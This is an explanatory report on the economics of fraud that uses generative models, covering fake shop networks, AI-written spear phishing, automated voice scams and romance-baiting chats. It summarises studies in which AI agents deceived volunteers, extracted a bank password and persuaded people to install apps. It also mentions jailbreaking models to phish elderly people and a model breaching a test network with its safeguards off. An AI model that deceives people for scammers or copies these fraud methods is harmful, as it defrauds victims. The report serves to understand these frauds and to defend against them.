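# Profit-motivated misuse of generative models and how its income can be cut off

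## What is profit-motivated misuse of generative models, and how does it earn money?

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, audio, video or computer code. Profit-motivated misuse means using them to earn money by deceiving or harming people. A scammer may have a chatbot write affectionate messages to dozens of strangers at once, or a website may charge its users for fake nude pictures of women they know. Most of these trades are older than generative models. Romance scammers and sellers of counterfeit handbags made a living online long before chatbots, and researchers had already learned a good deal about their costs, suppliers and customers.

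Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, define misuse as the deliberate use of generative tools for actions that may cause harm, together with attacks on the AI systems themselves. They exclude accidents in which a model malfunctions. The team, from Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google, sorted 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024 by the goal behind each. About 27% aimed to sway opinion, 21% to make money from products, services or content, 18% to defraud someone and 6% to harass. Profit-motivated misuse covers both the money-making and the fraud cases, which together make up about 39% of the total. Because these shares depend on what journalists noticed, they probably understate less visible frauds.

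Misuse can also have motives other than profit. Political misuse aims to win votes or influence opinion. Marchal and colleagues list robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice, apparently to keep New Hampshire voters at home. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported a count of more than 200 AI-made commercials, but such commercials are misuse only if they deceive. Personal misuse targets private individuals. *Teen boy used AI to create sexually explicit images of their daughters* (Littlehales, 2026) reports on a teenager who faces several sexual exploitation charges over manipulated pictures of girls. In an example of state-backed misuse, described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), users in China had ChatGPT write comments in which supposed Americans blamed data centres for their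 electricity bills. The users were probably staff of a private technology company with provincial governments as clients.

The staff of that company presumably drew salaries, but their client was paying for influence, so the presence of money does not settle the motive. OpenAI found that most of the posts drew little or no visible engagement, whereas a fraudster whose messages drew no response would earn nothing. The content does not reveal the motive either. In the data of Marchal and colleagues, fake sexual imagery of adults appears 11 times with a money-making goal, 8 times with harassment and twice with fraud.

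### Who pays

In fraud, the money comes from victims who believe in something false, such as a lover, an investment or a pair of shoes on its way in the post. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, very likely in Cambodia, that led Indonesian men through a series of "missions", each with a larger payment than the last. The scammers' own messages suggested that they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this figure.

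Other operators have willing customers. A nudify service turns photographs of real people into fake nude or sexual images without their consent. This harms the people pictured, but a buyer who gets the images he ordered has little reason to ask his bank for a refund. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, a 2015 survey of research on online crime, Thomas, Huang and colleagues place criminal businesses on a spectrum from selling products to outright theft, and expect more disputed card charges and more complaints towards the theft end.

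Content farms mass-produce cheap material to collect advertising money, royalties or other per-item payments from platforms. Marchal and colleagues found private individuals and some small companies producing large numbers of AI-written articles, books and product advertisements for sites such as Amazon and Etsy. The same method can be used wherever a company pays by the piece, such as for each stream of a song or each report of a security flaw. Much of this is legal, and some of it doesn't break platform rules either. Unlike a fraud victim, though, the platform holds the money until it decides to pay. In online advertising, for example, Thomas and colleagues describe how a network that judges a click to be fake does not pay the site that hosted it.

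Offenders also pay one another for tools, fake accounts and laundering. Thomas and colleagues call the activities that bring in money from outside "profit centres" and the suppliers behind them "support centres". The research they surveyed found prices as low as $1 to $20 for a thousand Twitter accounts and $1 to $2 for a thousand solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated sign-ups. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) point out that such specialised suppliers make it easier for newcomers to start, because they can buy what they cannot do themselves. The suppliers' income originally comes from victims, customers or platforms, so a fall in fraud revenue eventually reduces it too.

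### A fake shop, step by step

An operator turns content into money through a value chain of five steps: generation, distribution, conversion, payment and cash-out. A fake online shop needs all five, and one network of such shops is unusually well documented because a security researcher, Matthias Marx, got into its systems. In *BogusBazaar*, Marx (2024) counted more than 75,000 web domains and over a million orders since 2021, worth more than $50 million, although not every order led to a successful payment. Marx describes templates and scripts, not generative models, so the case shows what the business needs whether a person, a script or a model writes the product pages.

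Generation means building the shop. BogusBazaar's core team wrote the software and adapted plug-ins for WordPress, a common website system. Semi-automatic tools gave each shop its own name and logo. Employees on monthly salaries loaded the product data and pictures, according to heise's *38C3*, a German news report on Marx's later findings. This is the work a generative model can most obviously take over. Microsoft's *AI-powered deception*, a 2025 briefing on fraud, describes storefronts with AI-made product descriptions, images, customer reviews and business histories.

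Distribution means getting shoppers to see the fake shops. BogusBazaar preferred expired domains that still had a good reputation with Google, so the search engine unwittingly supplied its visibility. Other groups manipulate search rankings. *Uncovering Black-hat SEO based fake E-commerce scam groups from their redirectors* (2025) sorted fake shops from a Japanese dataset into 1,118 possible groups and followed the 17 largest over time. Shoppers also arrive through social media, and Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* names Facebook and YouTube as the main starting points.

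Conversion is the moment when a visitor decides to pay. To persuade visitors, BogusBazaar relied on low prices for well-known brands of shoes and clothing, and on pages tidy enough not to raise suspicion. The shop handles this step itself, perhaps with fake reviews from outside.

Taking payment also depends on legitimate companies. To accept cards, a seller needs a merchant account, which an acquiring bank (the bank that accepts card payments on a seller's behalf) provides directly or through a processor such as PayPal or Stripe. BogusBazaar stole card details and charged for goods that it mostly never sent, sometimes doing both to the same shopper. In those cases, a fake payment page collected the card details and showed an error message, then passed the shopper to a working page that started a payment through a processor. When a processor blocked one payment page for fraud, the network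 could swap in another without changing the shop front. heise also reports that the PayPal page had the shopper make a donation, which PayPal does not refund.

Cash-out turns the takings into funds the operator can spend. The operator has to move money out of the merchant account before somebody freezes it, and a stolen card number earns the operator nothing until someone buys it or uses it to buy goods. The suppliers at this stage are launderers and money mules, who receive stolen money in their bank accounts and pass it on. Thomas and colleagues note that many mules reportedly answered work-from-home advertisements and are victims themselves.

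Few operators do all of this alone. BogusBazaar worked like a franchise, with the core team running the servers and software while franchisees ran individual shops day to day. In an affiliate programme, the operator runs the shop, takes the payments and handles the orders, while independent promoters bring in customers for a commission. In the spam trade that Thomas and colleagues surveyed, that commission was 30–50% of each sale. Promoters have no stock to lose and can switch programmes whenever one fails. The operator can sign up hundreds of ineffective promoters at almost no cost, because it pays only for sales.

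Suppliers also buy from other suppliers. In an example from the same survey, a seller of replica handbags on Twitter buys fake accounts from a merchant, who pays for CAPTCHA solvers, phone numbers and internet addresses that Twitter has not yet blocked. Some groups instead keep the work in house. The fake dating agency in OpenAI's account had its own "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team", and its Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking workers.

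### The arithmetic of profit

One accounting identity describes all these businesses:

profit = (people reached × conversion rate × average payment × share kept after payment costs) − (cost per person reached × people reached) − fixed costs

People reached are those who see the advertisement, message or listing. The conversion rate is the share of them who pay. In one study that Thomas and colleagues cite, 2.2% of people who saw a fake virus warning bought the useless software it advertised. The average payment is the total each payer sends, on average, including repeat purchases and, in long scams, repeated transfers. The dating scammers estimated it for each victim, and their daily reports gave each man a "kill" value, the sum to aim for in the final extraction.

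The share kept is what remains of each payment after processing fees, refunds, forced refunds through the customer's bank (chargebacks) and the launderer's cut. Affiliate commissions are also deducted here, because the operator owes them only on a sale. Microsoft describes AI chatbots that protect the share kept by stalling angry customers with excuses, which delays chargebacks. The cost per person reached covers advertisements, accounts and the wages of staff who talk to people, including people who never pay. Fixed costs, such as software, templates and the core team's salaries, don't depend on how many people the operator reaches.

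For a content farm, the people reached are viewers or listeners, the conversion rate is the share of views the platform pays for, and the average payment is a fraction of a cent.

To see how the terms interact, suppose a fake shop spends 4 cents per person to reach a million people, 0.2% of them pay $50, the operator keeps 70%, and fixed costs are $10,000. The $50 is roughly the average order in Marx's figures, and the other numbers are invented.

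| Change to the business | Profit |
|---|---|
| None | $20,000 |
| A platform removes half the advertisements before anyone sees or pays for them | $5,000 |
| Warnings halve the conversion rate | −$15,000 |
| Payment limits cut the average payment to $40 | $6,000 |
| Fees and refunds cut the share kept to 50% | $0 |
| Reaching each person costs 6 cents | $0 |
| Fixed costs double | $10,000 |

An intervention can target any of these terms. The first four are multiplied together, so cutting any one of them by a given percentage reduces revenue by that percentage. Halving the number of people reached still hurts the operator less than halving the conversion rate, because the operator also spends less on advertising. A rise in costs matters more when the margin is thin. A two-cent increase would wipe out this shop's profit but barely affect an operation that took $5,000 from each victim.

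### Chokepoints and displacement

The table does not account for how operators respond. They look for a new supplier, platform or country, which criminologists call displacement. How long the loss lasts depends on how easily they can replace what the intervention took away.

A chokepoint is a step in the value chain that few suppliers provide and that is slow or expensive to replace. Web domains don't qualify, because many suppliers sell them and they are quick and cheap to replace. After Marx exposed BogusBazaar in 2024, the network stopped using expired domains and moved to cheap new ones. By late December, heise reported, almost 11,600 of some 15,900 known shops had addresses ending in ".store". Such a move may not restore the whole network, though. About 9,500 of the shops were still reachable, compared with roughly 22,500 active domains in April. Gaps in the list may explain some of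 that drop, but Marx also judged that the network had shrunk.

A network that relies on few suppliers is vulnerable to losing them only if they are hard to replace. Of the shops still online, 98.6% used Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic and so conceals where a site's real server is. But other firms relay traffic too, and a shop can run without a relay, though more exposed, so losing Cloudflare might set the network back by little more than some days of work. Payment accounts can be harder to replace, because a bank checks a new seller and may demand money up front. Even so, a network with spare accounts can survive the loss of one, as BogusBazaar's interchangeable payment pages suggest.

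It also matters whether the supplier has something to lose. An acquiring bank is liable for a seller's fraudulent charges, so it has a financial reason to act on a complaint about a fake shop. Google, whose Safe Browsing list browsers use to warn people away from malicious sites, had no comparable stake. Marx repeatedly tried and failed to get Google to add the network's domains automatically. The alternative was to fill in a web form, with a CAPTCHA, tens of thousands of times.

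## Which costs have generative models lowered, and which have they left alone?

Generative models have made it cheap to produce the text, translations, pictures, voices and web pages that scammers use, and increasingly their side of a conversation. They have had much less effect on the price of what scammers buy from companies or other criminals, such as established accounts, advertising space and money laundering.

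| Step | Work a model can take over | What the operator still has to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Writing, translation, images, synthetic voices, web pages, some coding | Access to a model, or a computer to run one on |
| Distribution | Research on each target, varied opening messages | Aged accounts, identity documents, phone numbers, web domains, advertising |
| Conversion | Answering replies, routine calls, weeks of friendly chat | Skilled staff to extract the largest sums |
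| Payment | Excuses that delay refunds | Merchant accounts, bank accounts |
| Cash-out | Almost nothing | Money mules, launderers |

Writing scam emails was already almost free by 2023. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), 1,000 personalised scam emails cost $10, or one cent each, and took under two hours. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which drew on people's public social media posts, each email cost 0.2 to 0.4 cents to generate. The difference matters little to an operator who pays about a cent to send each message.

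Translation may matter more, because it replaces people whom the operator would otherwise have to hire. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked in romance-baiting, a scam that builds a relationship over weeks and then draws the victim into a fake investment. The workers used ChatGPT to write to victims in languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Portuguese and Italian. Their teams also routinely used face-swapping software in short video calls to reassure victims that the new friend was real.

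Web pages and software were cheap to copy before models could write them. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that a replica investment platform, including source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Here a model mainly removes the operator's need for skill. This effect now extends to breaking into computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the institute's hardest test network in every completed run, without human help and with its cyber safeguards off.

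Generative models have barely lowered distribution costs. A model can write a dating profile, but it can't make the profile three years old, and an advertising platform charges for showing an advertisement whoever wrote it. Romance-baiting crews often buy the identities they use to set up profiles, at $70 to $100 each. Spam filters tend to block a web domain after roughly 100 messages, so mass email needs a steady supply of new domains. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this adds a cent to every email, at about $1 per domain. Phone scams need numbers that look local. The automated phone scammer built for research in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) used numbers from Twilio, a commercial telephone service.

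At the payment and cash-out steps, the operator pays other people to take risks. A launderer takes a cut of the proceeds, so laundering costs rise with any extra income a model helps bring in. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed considered laundering and running the fake investment platforms too important to automate.

### Personalised phishing emails

Phishing messages trick people into opening a link or giving up a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, which used to take someone's time for every target. When Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote emails to four people by hand, each took about 34 minutes. Their automated tool did the same work for about 4 cents.

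To compare the results, they recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them at random into four groups:

- **Ordinary spam:** the researchers had toned it down until email programs stopped blocking it. 12% clicked the link.
- **Human experts:** they wrote a single email about research jobs, broad enough to suit everyone in the group. 54% clicked.
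- **Full automation:** an AI agent searched the web for each person and wrote an individual email. 54% clicked.
- **Automation with a human editor:** a person could correct the agent's research and text before sending. 56% clicked.

Each group had about 25 people, so two clicks more or fewer would move a rate by eight percentage points, and the tie between the model and the experts is only approximate. The experts were also at a disadvantage, because their one email had to work for the whole group. A click is only the start of a fraud, and nobody in the experiment gave up a password or any money.

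Later experiments drew far fewer clicks. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They used open-weight models, which anyone can run on their own machine, to profile staff from web searches and write them personalized emails for less than 3 cents each. Of the people who received these emails, 10.0% clicked. When a phishing researcher wrote the emails, using the same kind of information and allowed seven minutes per person, 24.2% clicked, though only 99 people received them. Generic emails had a click rate of 4.1% when a person wrote them and 3.7% when a model did.

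The gap between 10.0% and 3.7% probably overstates what personalisation adds, because the generic emails went mostly to staff about whom the researchers had found nothing online. Among the 600 recipients of generic email who had some public information, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, depending on the subgroup. Other features of the study may have led it to understate the effect, since the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and the models were small. The click rates also don't account for emails a spam filter would block, because the sending server was on the filter's list of trusted senders. However, the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers ran them through it.

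Older people did not prove much easier to phish. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of under 5% per email. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email.

Adding more personal detail has limits too. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs and colleagues. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that a participant would say they'd click, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. These were stated intentions from people who knew the emails were fake. In the German experiment, which measured real clicks, the staff with the most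 information online were the least likely to click. Czybik and colleagues suggest this happened because the models paraphrased long profiles into vaguer emails.

### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues turned their click rates into money with a simple formula:

expected income per email = click rate × share of clicks that lead to a payment × average payment

One phishing study had no credible data on how many clicks lead to a payment, so it used three rates from ordinary online marketing: 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. The average payment, $136, is an industry estimate. At the middle rate and a 54% click rate, a fully automated email brings in an average of 54% × 2.35% × $136, or about $1.72. Each email costs 5 cents for the model and the sending domain, and takes one minute of a person's time.

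The table gives the resulting profit per hour of work, after subtracting the average Russian wage of $5.47 that the phisher could have earned elsewhere. The last column uses the same formula with the 10% click rate from the German university.

| Share of clicks that lead to a payment | Experts by hand, 54% click | Automated, 54% click | Automated, 10% click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$4.60 | $17.90 | −$3.60 |
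| 2.35% | −$2.00 | $94.80 | $10.70 |
| 7.9% | $6.10 | $338.60 | $56.00 |

The study's best-known result, repeated in the journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable. That figure appears to rest on the bottom row, the only one in which manual spear phishing makes money. The manual profit there is close to zero, so a large multiple is easy to reach. The absolute figures are more informative, but they depend heavily on the click rate. Lowering it from 54% to 10% removes more than 80% of the hourly profit in every row.

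The operator also has to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. Recovering that takes about 10,200 emails at the middle rate, or about 90,000 with a 10% click rate. None of these calculations counts the work of turning a click into a payment, so the hourly profits are probably too high and the break-even email counts too low.

### Phone calls

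A phone scam needs one caller for every victim, so automation could in principle save more on phone scams than on email scams. Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024), in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, gave a voice model a web browser and had it try five scams, five times each, on a researcher who played a gullible victim. It completed 36% of the attempts. In the most elaborate scam, it talked the researcher into revealing a bank password and security code, logged in to the bank's real website and transferred money. The whole scam took about three minutes.

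A successful run cost under 75 cents on average, ranging from 12 cents for a cryptocurrency theft to $2.51 for the bank transfer. Those averages leave out failed attempts, and the bank transfer worked only one time in five, so its true cost per success could be several times higher. Fang and colleagues did not test persuasion, because their victim was ready to believe anything.

Figueiredo and colleagues tested a system that phoned 240 people playing employees of a made-up company, and 52% gave away information they were supposed to protect. The share was 77% among participants who received no warning about such calls and 33% among those who received the strongest warning. Each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on how much the participants knew about the risk. The participants were guarding an imaginary employer's secrets, so 52% is a poor guide to how many people would hand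 over their own savings.

Whether those prices were low depends on the wages of the people the system would replace. At the Russian wage used in the phishing calculation, 50 cents buys about five and a half minutes of a person's time. So in 2024 an automated caller was not obviously cheaper than a person making short calls from a low-wage country, though it could have made many more calls at once.

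### Weeks of conversation

Romance-baiting takes far more labour than a phone call, and the study by Gressel and colleagues is the most detailed look at how much of that labour a model could do. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom traffickers had forced into the job. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample is not random.

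The scam has three stages. First, workers send out large numbers of casual messages, such as texts to a "wrong number", and sort the people who reply. They then spend weeks or months building trust with the promising ones. Finally, senior staff take over and press the victim to invest more and more in a fake platform. The first two stages follow scripts. Workers copied and pasted prepared dialogue, and managers trained them to give targets "emotional value".

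The finding that 87% of the labour is scripted conversation comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, which the researchers mapped from insiders' accounts and staffing data. In that division, 87% of the staff worked on those first two stages. This share of staff isn't the same as a share of costs, because forced labourers earn little and a syndicate also pays for buildings, guards and protection by local officials.

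All 34 insiders interviewed about AI from late 2024 onward described using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish their drafts, translate messages, or write a reply based on a victim's chat history. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to keep several conversations going at once. None reported a model running the whole trust-building stage alone. The insiders said the main obstacle was price, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

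Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do the trust-building. They enrolled 32 volunteers, ten of whom dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. The other 22 texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were human. One partner was a person from the university with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a language model, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run through software that split its replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

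At the end of the week, participants rated their trust in each partner on standard questionnaires. The model scored higher overall (p = 0.007, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about seven times in a thousand). The difference was clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The model also scored higher on reliability and on a separate scale of online trust, but those gaps were not statistically significant. Participants sent the model 70–80% of their messages.

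On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. In the group of 22, 46% (about ten people) complied with the model and 18% (about four) with the human. The human recommended a puzzle game and the model a productivity app, so the choice of app may explain part of the gap.

Installing an app resembles one step of the real scam, in which victims sign up to an investment platform before losing money on it. The request tests whether people will act on the suggestion of a friend they have known for a week. But the app was free, and someone willing to try it may well refuse to send $5,000 to a stranger. The 46% is therefore not the scam's conversion rate, and there is no particular reason to expect the ratio between the model's rate and the human's to be the same when money is at stake.

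The comparison could overstate or understate how well a model does this work. Real scammers have months of practice, and some work under threat of violence, so they may outperform university staff with six hours of training. The participants had also agreed to chat every day, whereas many real targets ignore the first message. But the participants were mostly university people, who may be harder to fool than a typical victim, and the model dated from early 2025. The experiment does show that the people doing the most labour-intensive part of the scam are not obviously better at it than a model.

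The last stage of the scam, taking the victim's money, seemed less likely to be automated than earlier stages, at least up to 2025. Insiders said in interviews that scam operations hand the victim to their most skilled staff at this point, because a mistake can waste weeks of work. Few people work on this stage, so automating it would also save little.

### Labour-heavy scams and mass mailings

How much an operator saves depends on how much human time each potential victim used to take. Mass mailing took almost none. By Heiding and colleagues' figures, writing a template takes 15 minutes, or $1.37 at the Russian wage, while sending it to 100,000 people costs around $1,000 in new domains. A model that writes the template for free therefore saves the operator about a tenth of one per cent. Their profit estimates obscure this because they charge 15 minutes of labour to every spam email, so mass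 phishing shows a loss in every scenario. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), traditional phishing was still the cheapest method, even compared with the AI-written alternatives. At the German university, the model's generic emails attracted no more clicks than the human-written one.

Individually researched emails are at the other extreme. Each takes a person 34 minutes, which costs about $3.10 at the same wage, and automation cuts that to 5 cents, a saving of 98%. The main effect of a model on a mass mailer may be to make these emails a realistic alternative, since they cost only a few cents more per message.

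Generative models could save the most money in long scams, because workers in these scams also spend time on false positives, the people who reply and chat but never pay. Before the weeks of conversation begin, romance-baiting crews drop targets who have little money, answer rarely or keep raising doubts. If a model could hold those conversations for less than a worker costs, crews would lose much less by continuing to talk to targets who seem unlikely to pay.

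## When does cheaper generation raise profits, and when does it not?

Cheaper generation helps an operator most when the cost of producing messages or conversations was limiting the business. That cost hardly limited email spam, because spammers could already produce hundreds of millions of messages. In 2008, researchers found a way to measure what those messages earned.

### What 350 million spam emails earned

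In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam on its controllers' orders. They ran eight of the machines that relayed these orders and altered the orders so that links in the emails led to their own harmless copies of the advertised websites. One was a copy of an online pharmacy that mainly sold Viagra and similar drugs. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page. The researchers counted each such attempt as a sale.

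Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send 347.6 million of these pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million, the site had 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails the computers tried to send. The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88 in total. Real income might have been lower, since some buyers could have changed their minds or had their cards refused.

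At that rate, a million emails brought in about $7.90. If Storm was promoting the pharmacy through an affiliate programme, as Kanich and colleagues believed, it would have kept about half. Hiring someone to send a million spam emails cost nearly $80 at the time, so a promoter paying that price would have lost most of the money. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's controllers were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, in which case their main expense was paying two or three good programmers. The researchers had intercepted only about 1.5% of the network and estimated that the whole network, running continuously, could have taken in $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam. They warned other researchers not to apply their conversion rate elsewhere, and the annual estimate rests on only 28 sales.

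Storm's software already filled in templates so that every message was different, so a generative model could have saved its controllers very little on writing. Better wording might have raised income by persuading more people to click or buy, but it would not have stopped mail servers from rejecting the sender. Of the Storm computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single blocklist of known spam sources.

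### Conversations that lead nowhere

Storm's controllers lost almost nothing when someone ignored an email. A scammer who has to talk to people loses time on every false positive. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out what this does to the choice of targets. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from a population of N people and three quantities:

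- d is the density of viable targets, meaning the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them.
- G is the net gain from pursuing a viable target.
- C is the cost of pursuing someone who turns out not to be viable.

The scammer can't see who is viable but has clues, such as where people live or how they answer, and can use them to rank everyone from most to least promising. Working down that list, the scammer reaches a growing share of the viable targets (the true positive rate, t) and also a growing share of everyone else (the false positive rate, f). Profit is then:

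profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

The best prospects are at the top, so each further step down the list adds fewer viable targets and more false positives. The scammer should stop when the gain from the next few viable targets only just covers the cost of the false positives that come with them. That happens where:

increase in t ÷ increase in f = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G)

Herley calls this the optimal operating point. The left-hand side is the slope of the curve of t against f, which is steepest at the top of the list. A high value on the right-hand side therefore means that the scammer has to be very selective.

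Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and each viable person brings in $2,000. The slope at the stopping point is about 100 if a fruitless conversation costs $20, and about 1 if it costs 20 cents. The number of victims also depends on how well the scammer can rank people. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer ranks a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time. The table applies the curve from that example to a million people, 100 of whom are viable.

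| | Conversations at $20 | Conversations at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viable targets pursued | 5.2% | 81.8% |
| Share of other people pursued | 0.029% | 18.2% |
| Victims who pay | 5 | 82 |
| Fruitless conversations | 290 | 182,000 |
| Income from victims | $10,400 | $163,600 |
| Cost of fruitless conversations | $5,800 | $36,400 |
| Profit | $4,600 | $127,200 |

Only about $5,700 of the extra profit comes from holding the same 290 conversations more cheaply, at 20 cents each. The other $117,000 or so comes from people who were unprofitable to pursue before. At 20 cents each, the scammer could talk to all million people and roughly break even.

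These prices are invented, and the lower one assumes that software can carry a conversation all the way to a payment. The romance-baiting insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed thought a model would cost more than trafficked workers, so for them C had not yet fallen.

Herley's model may also explain why so many scam emails contain an absurd story. Of the emails on one website that collects them, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named a different West African country, although many people associate Nigeria with scams. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but dealing with people who reply takes time. A far-fetched story puts off nearly everyone who would otherwise reply, use up hours of the scammer's time, and then see through the scam. A believable email would attract some additional people who would eventually pay, but far more who would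 not.

Herley did not test this against scammers' actual earnings, and the pattern might also arise because scammers copy old emails. But if conversation is cheap, a scammer has much less reason to put off doubters, and it becomes worthwhile to tell a plausible story and keep talking to people who hesitate.

Cheap conversation also lets people start with less money. In another of Herley's examples, a scammer spends $20 on each target and one target in 1,000 pays. A scammer with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before finding a first victim. At 20 cents a target, the same sum pays for 50,000 attempts, and finding no victim is practically impossible.

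The same reasoning explains why most people escape most attacks, even if they are careless. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals who target internet users for money need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of people attacked or an efficient way of finding viable targets. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a dog's name, which may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concludes that attacks that require effort for each person will reach only a tiny fraction of the population. Automated spear phishing weakens that protection because it costs little more than spam.

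### More scammers and warier victims

The calculation so far assumes a scammer with no competitors. If everyone can buy the same model, others will pursue the same victims. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, compare phishing to fishing in the open sea, where nobody can keep other boats out. New boats keep arriving until the average catch pays no better than other work.

In their model, phishers share a pool of money that people could be tricked out of. The pool refills slowly, and each theft can remove more than the stolen sum, because the victim becomes more careful with the rest. New phishers keep joining until the average one earns only what he could earn elsewhere. If a new tool makes phishing cheaper, the first people to use it make a profit. Others copy them, everybody sends more, and the average take falls until it matches the new, lower cost.

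Whether victims lose more or less money in the end depends on how much scamming was already going on. Suppose an hour of scamming brings in $40 when hardly anyone does it, and $1 less for every 1,000 hours a month that scammers work in total. The hourly cost includes what the scammer could have earned elsewhere.

| Cost of an hour's scamming | Total hours a month | Average take per hour | Total take a month |
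|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 10,000 | $30 | $300,000 |
| $20 | 20,000 | $20 | $400,000 |
| $10 | 30,000 | $10 | $300,000 |
| $4 | 36,000 | $4 | $144,000 |

The average scammer only breaks even in every row. Victims' total losses rise when costs fall from $30 to $20, but halve when costs fall from $10 to $4, even though scammers work more hours than ever. Herley and Florêncio believed that phishing was already in the crowded part of the range, since one survey estimated that 66% of the population had received a phishing email. They therefore read the growing volume of phishing as a sign of poor returns.

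Romance-baiting may be nearer the top of the table, because long conversations are expensive and few people have been through one. If so, cheaper conversation would increase total losses from romance-baiting, at least for a while, even as it made ordinary phishing less profitable. In either case, the number of scam messages does not reliably indicate how much scammers earn.

Herley and Florêncio argue that phishing pays badly. They estimate that 0.37% of American web users type a password into a phishing site each year, that half of those lose money, and that each victim loses $200. With 165 million users, that comes to $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a widely cited survey figure. But $200 is the median loss in that survey, and a total has to use the mean, which was $886 and would give about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio avoided the mean because a few people who exaggerate can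 inflate it greatly. That is a fair worry, but a few people with real and very large losses would raise it too. The estimate is better evidence that the survey figures were unreliable than that phishing paid badly.

The model describes an average, and individual operators can do much better. Scammers with something rivals can't easily copy, such as a dependable launderer, can keep profiting after the price of messages collapses. Writing and conversation are becoming the easy part of a scam. In *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley told Dark Reading that automation turns phishing into low-skill work, and that "low-skill jobs pay like low-skill jobs".

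Growing public suspicion hurts scammers in a different way, by lowering d, the density of viable targets. In the million-person example with 20-cent conversations, suppose warnings cut the number of viable targets from 100 to 50. The remaining targets are harder to pick out, so it is profitable to pursue only about 70% of them, down from 82%. Profit falls by about 60%, to roughly $50,000. Herley shows that the losses get steeper as victims become rarer, and that a tenfold fall in density can mean a thousandfold fall in the number of victims found.

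### Cheaper messages against dearer payments

Generation is only one of an operator's costs, and in many scams a small one. For example, a scam that reaches 100,000 people and gets $1,000 from 0.1% of them takes in $100,000. At 2 cents a message, sending one message to each person costs $2,000, while mules, launderers and payment fees together take 10% of the income, or $10,000.

| | Messages | Payment costs | What is left |
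|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2,000 | $10,000 | $88,000 |
| Messages become 100 times cheaper | $20 | $10,000 | $89,980 |
| Payment costs rise to 40% of income | $2,000 | $40,000 | $58,000 |
| Both changes | $20 | $40,000 | $59,980 |

The operator was spending $2,000 on messages, so making them a hundred times cheaper adds $1,980 to profit, and even free messages could add no more than $2,000. The rise in payment costs removes $30,000, about fifteen times what the cheaper messages add.

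The comparison changes if staff are the main expense. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 people reply, and each reply takes $12 of a worker's time. Staff then cost $60,000, and the original profit is only $28,000. A model that handles each reply for $1 would save $55,000, which more than covers the higher payment costs. A romance-baiting crew would be in roughly this situation if models became cheaper than its workers.

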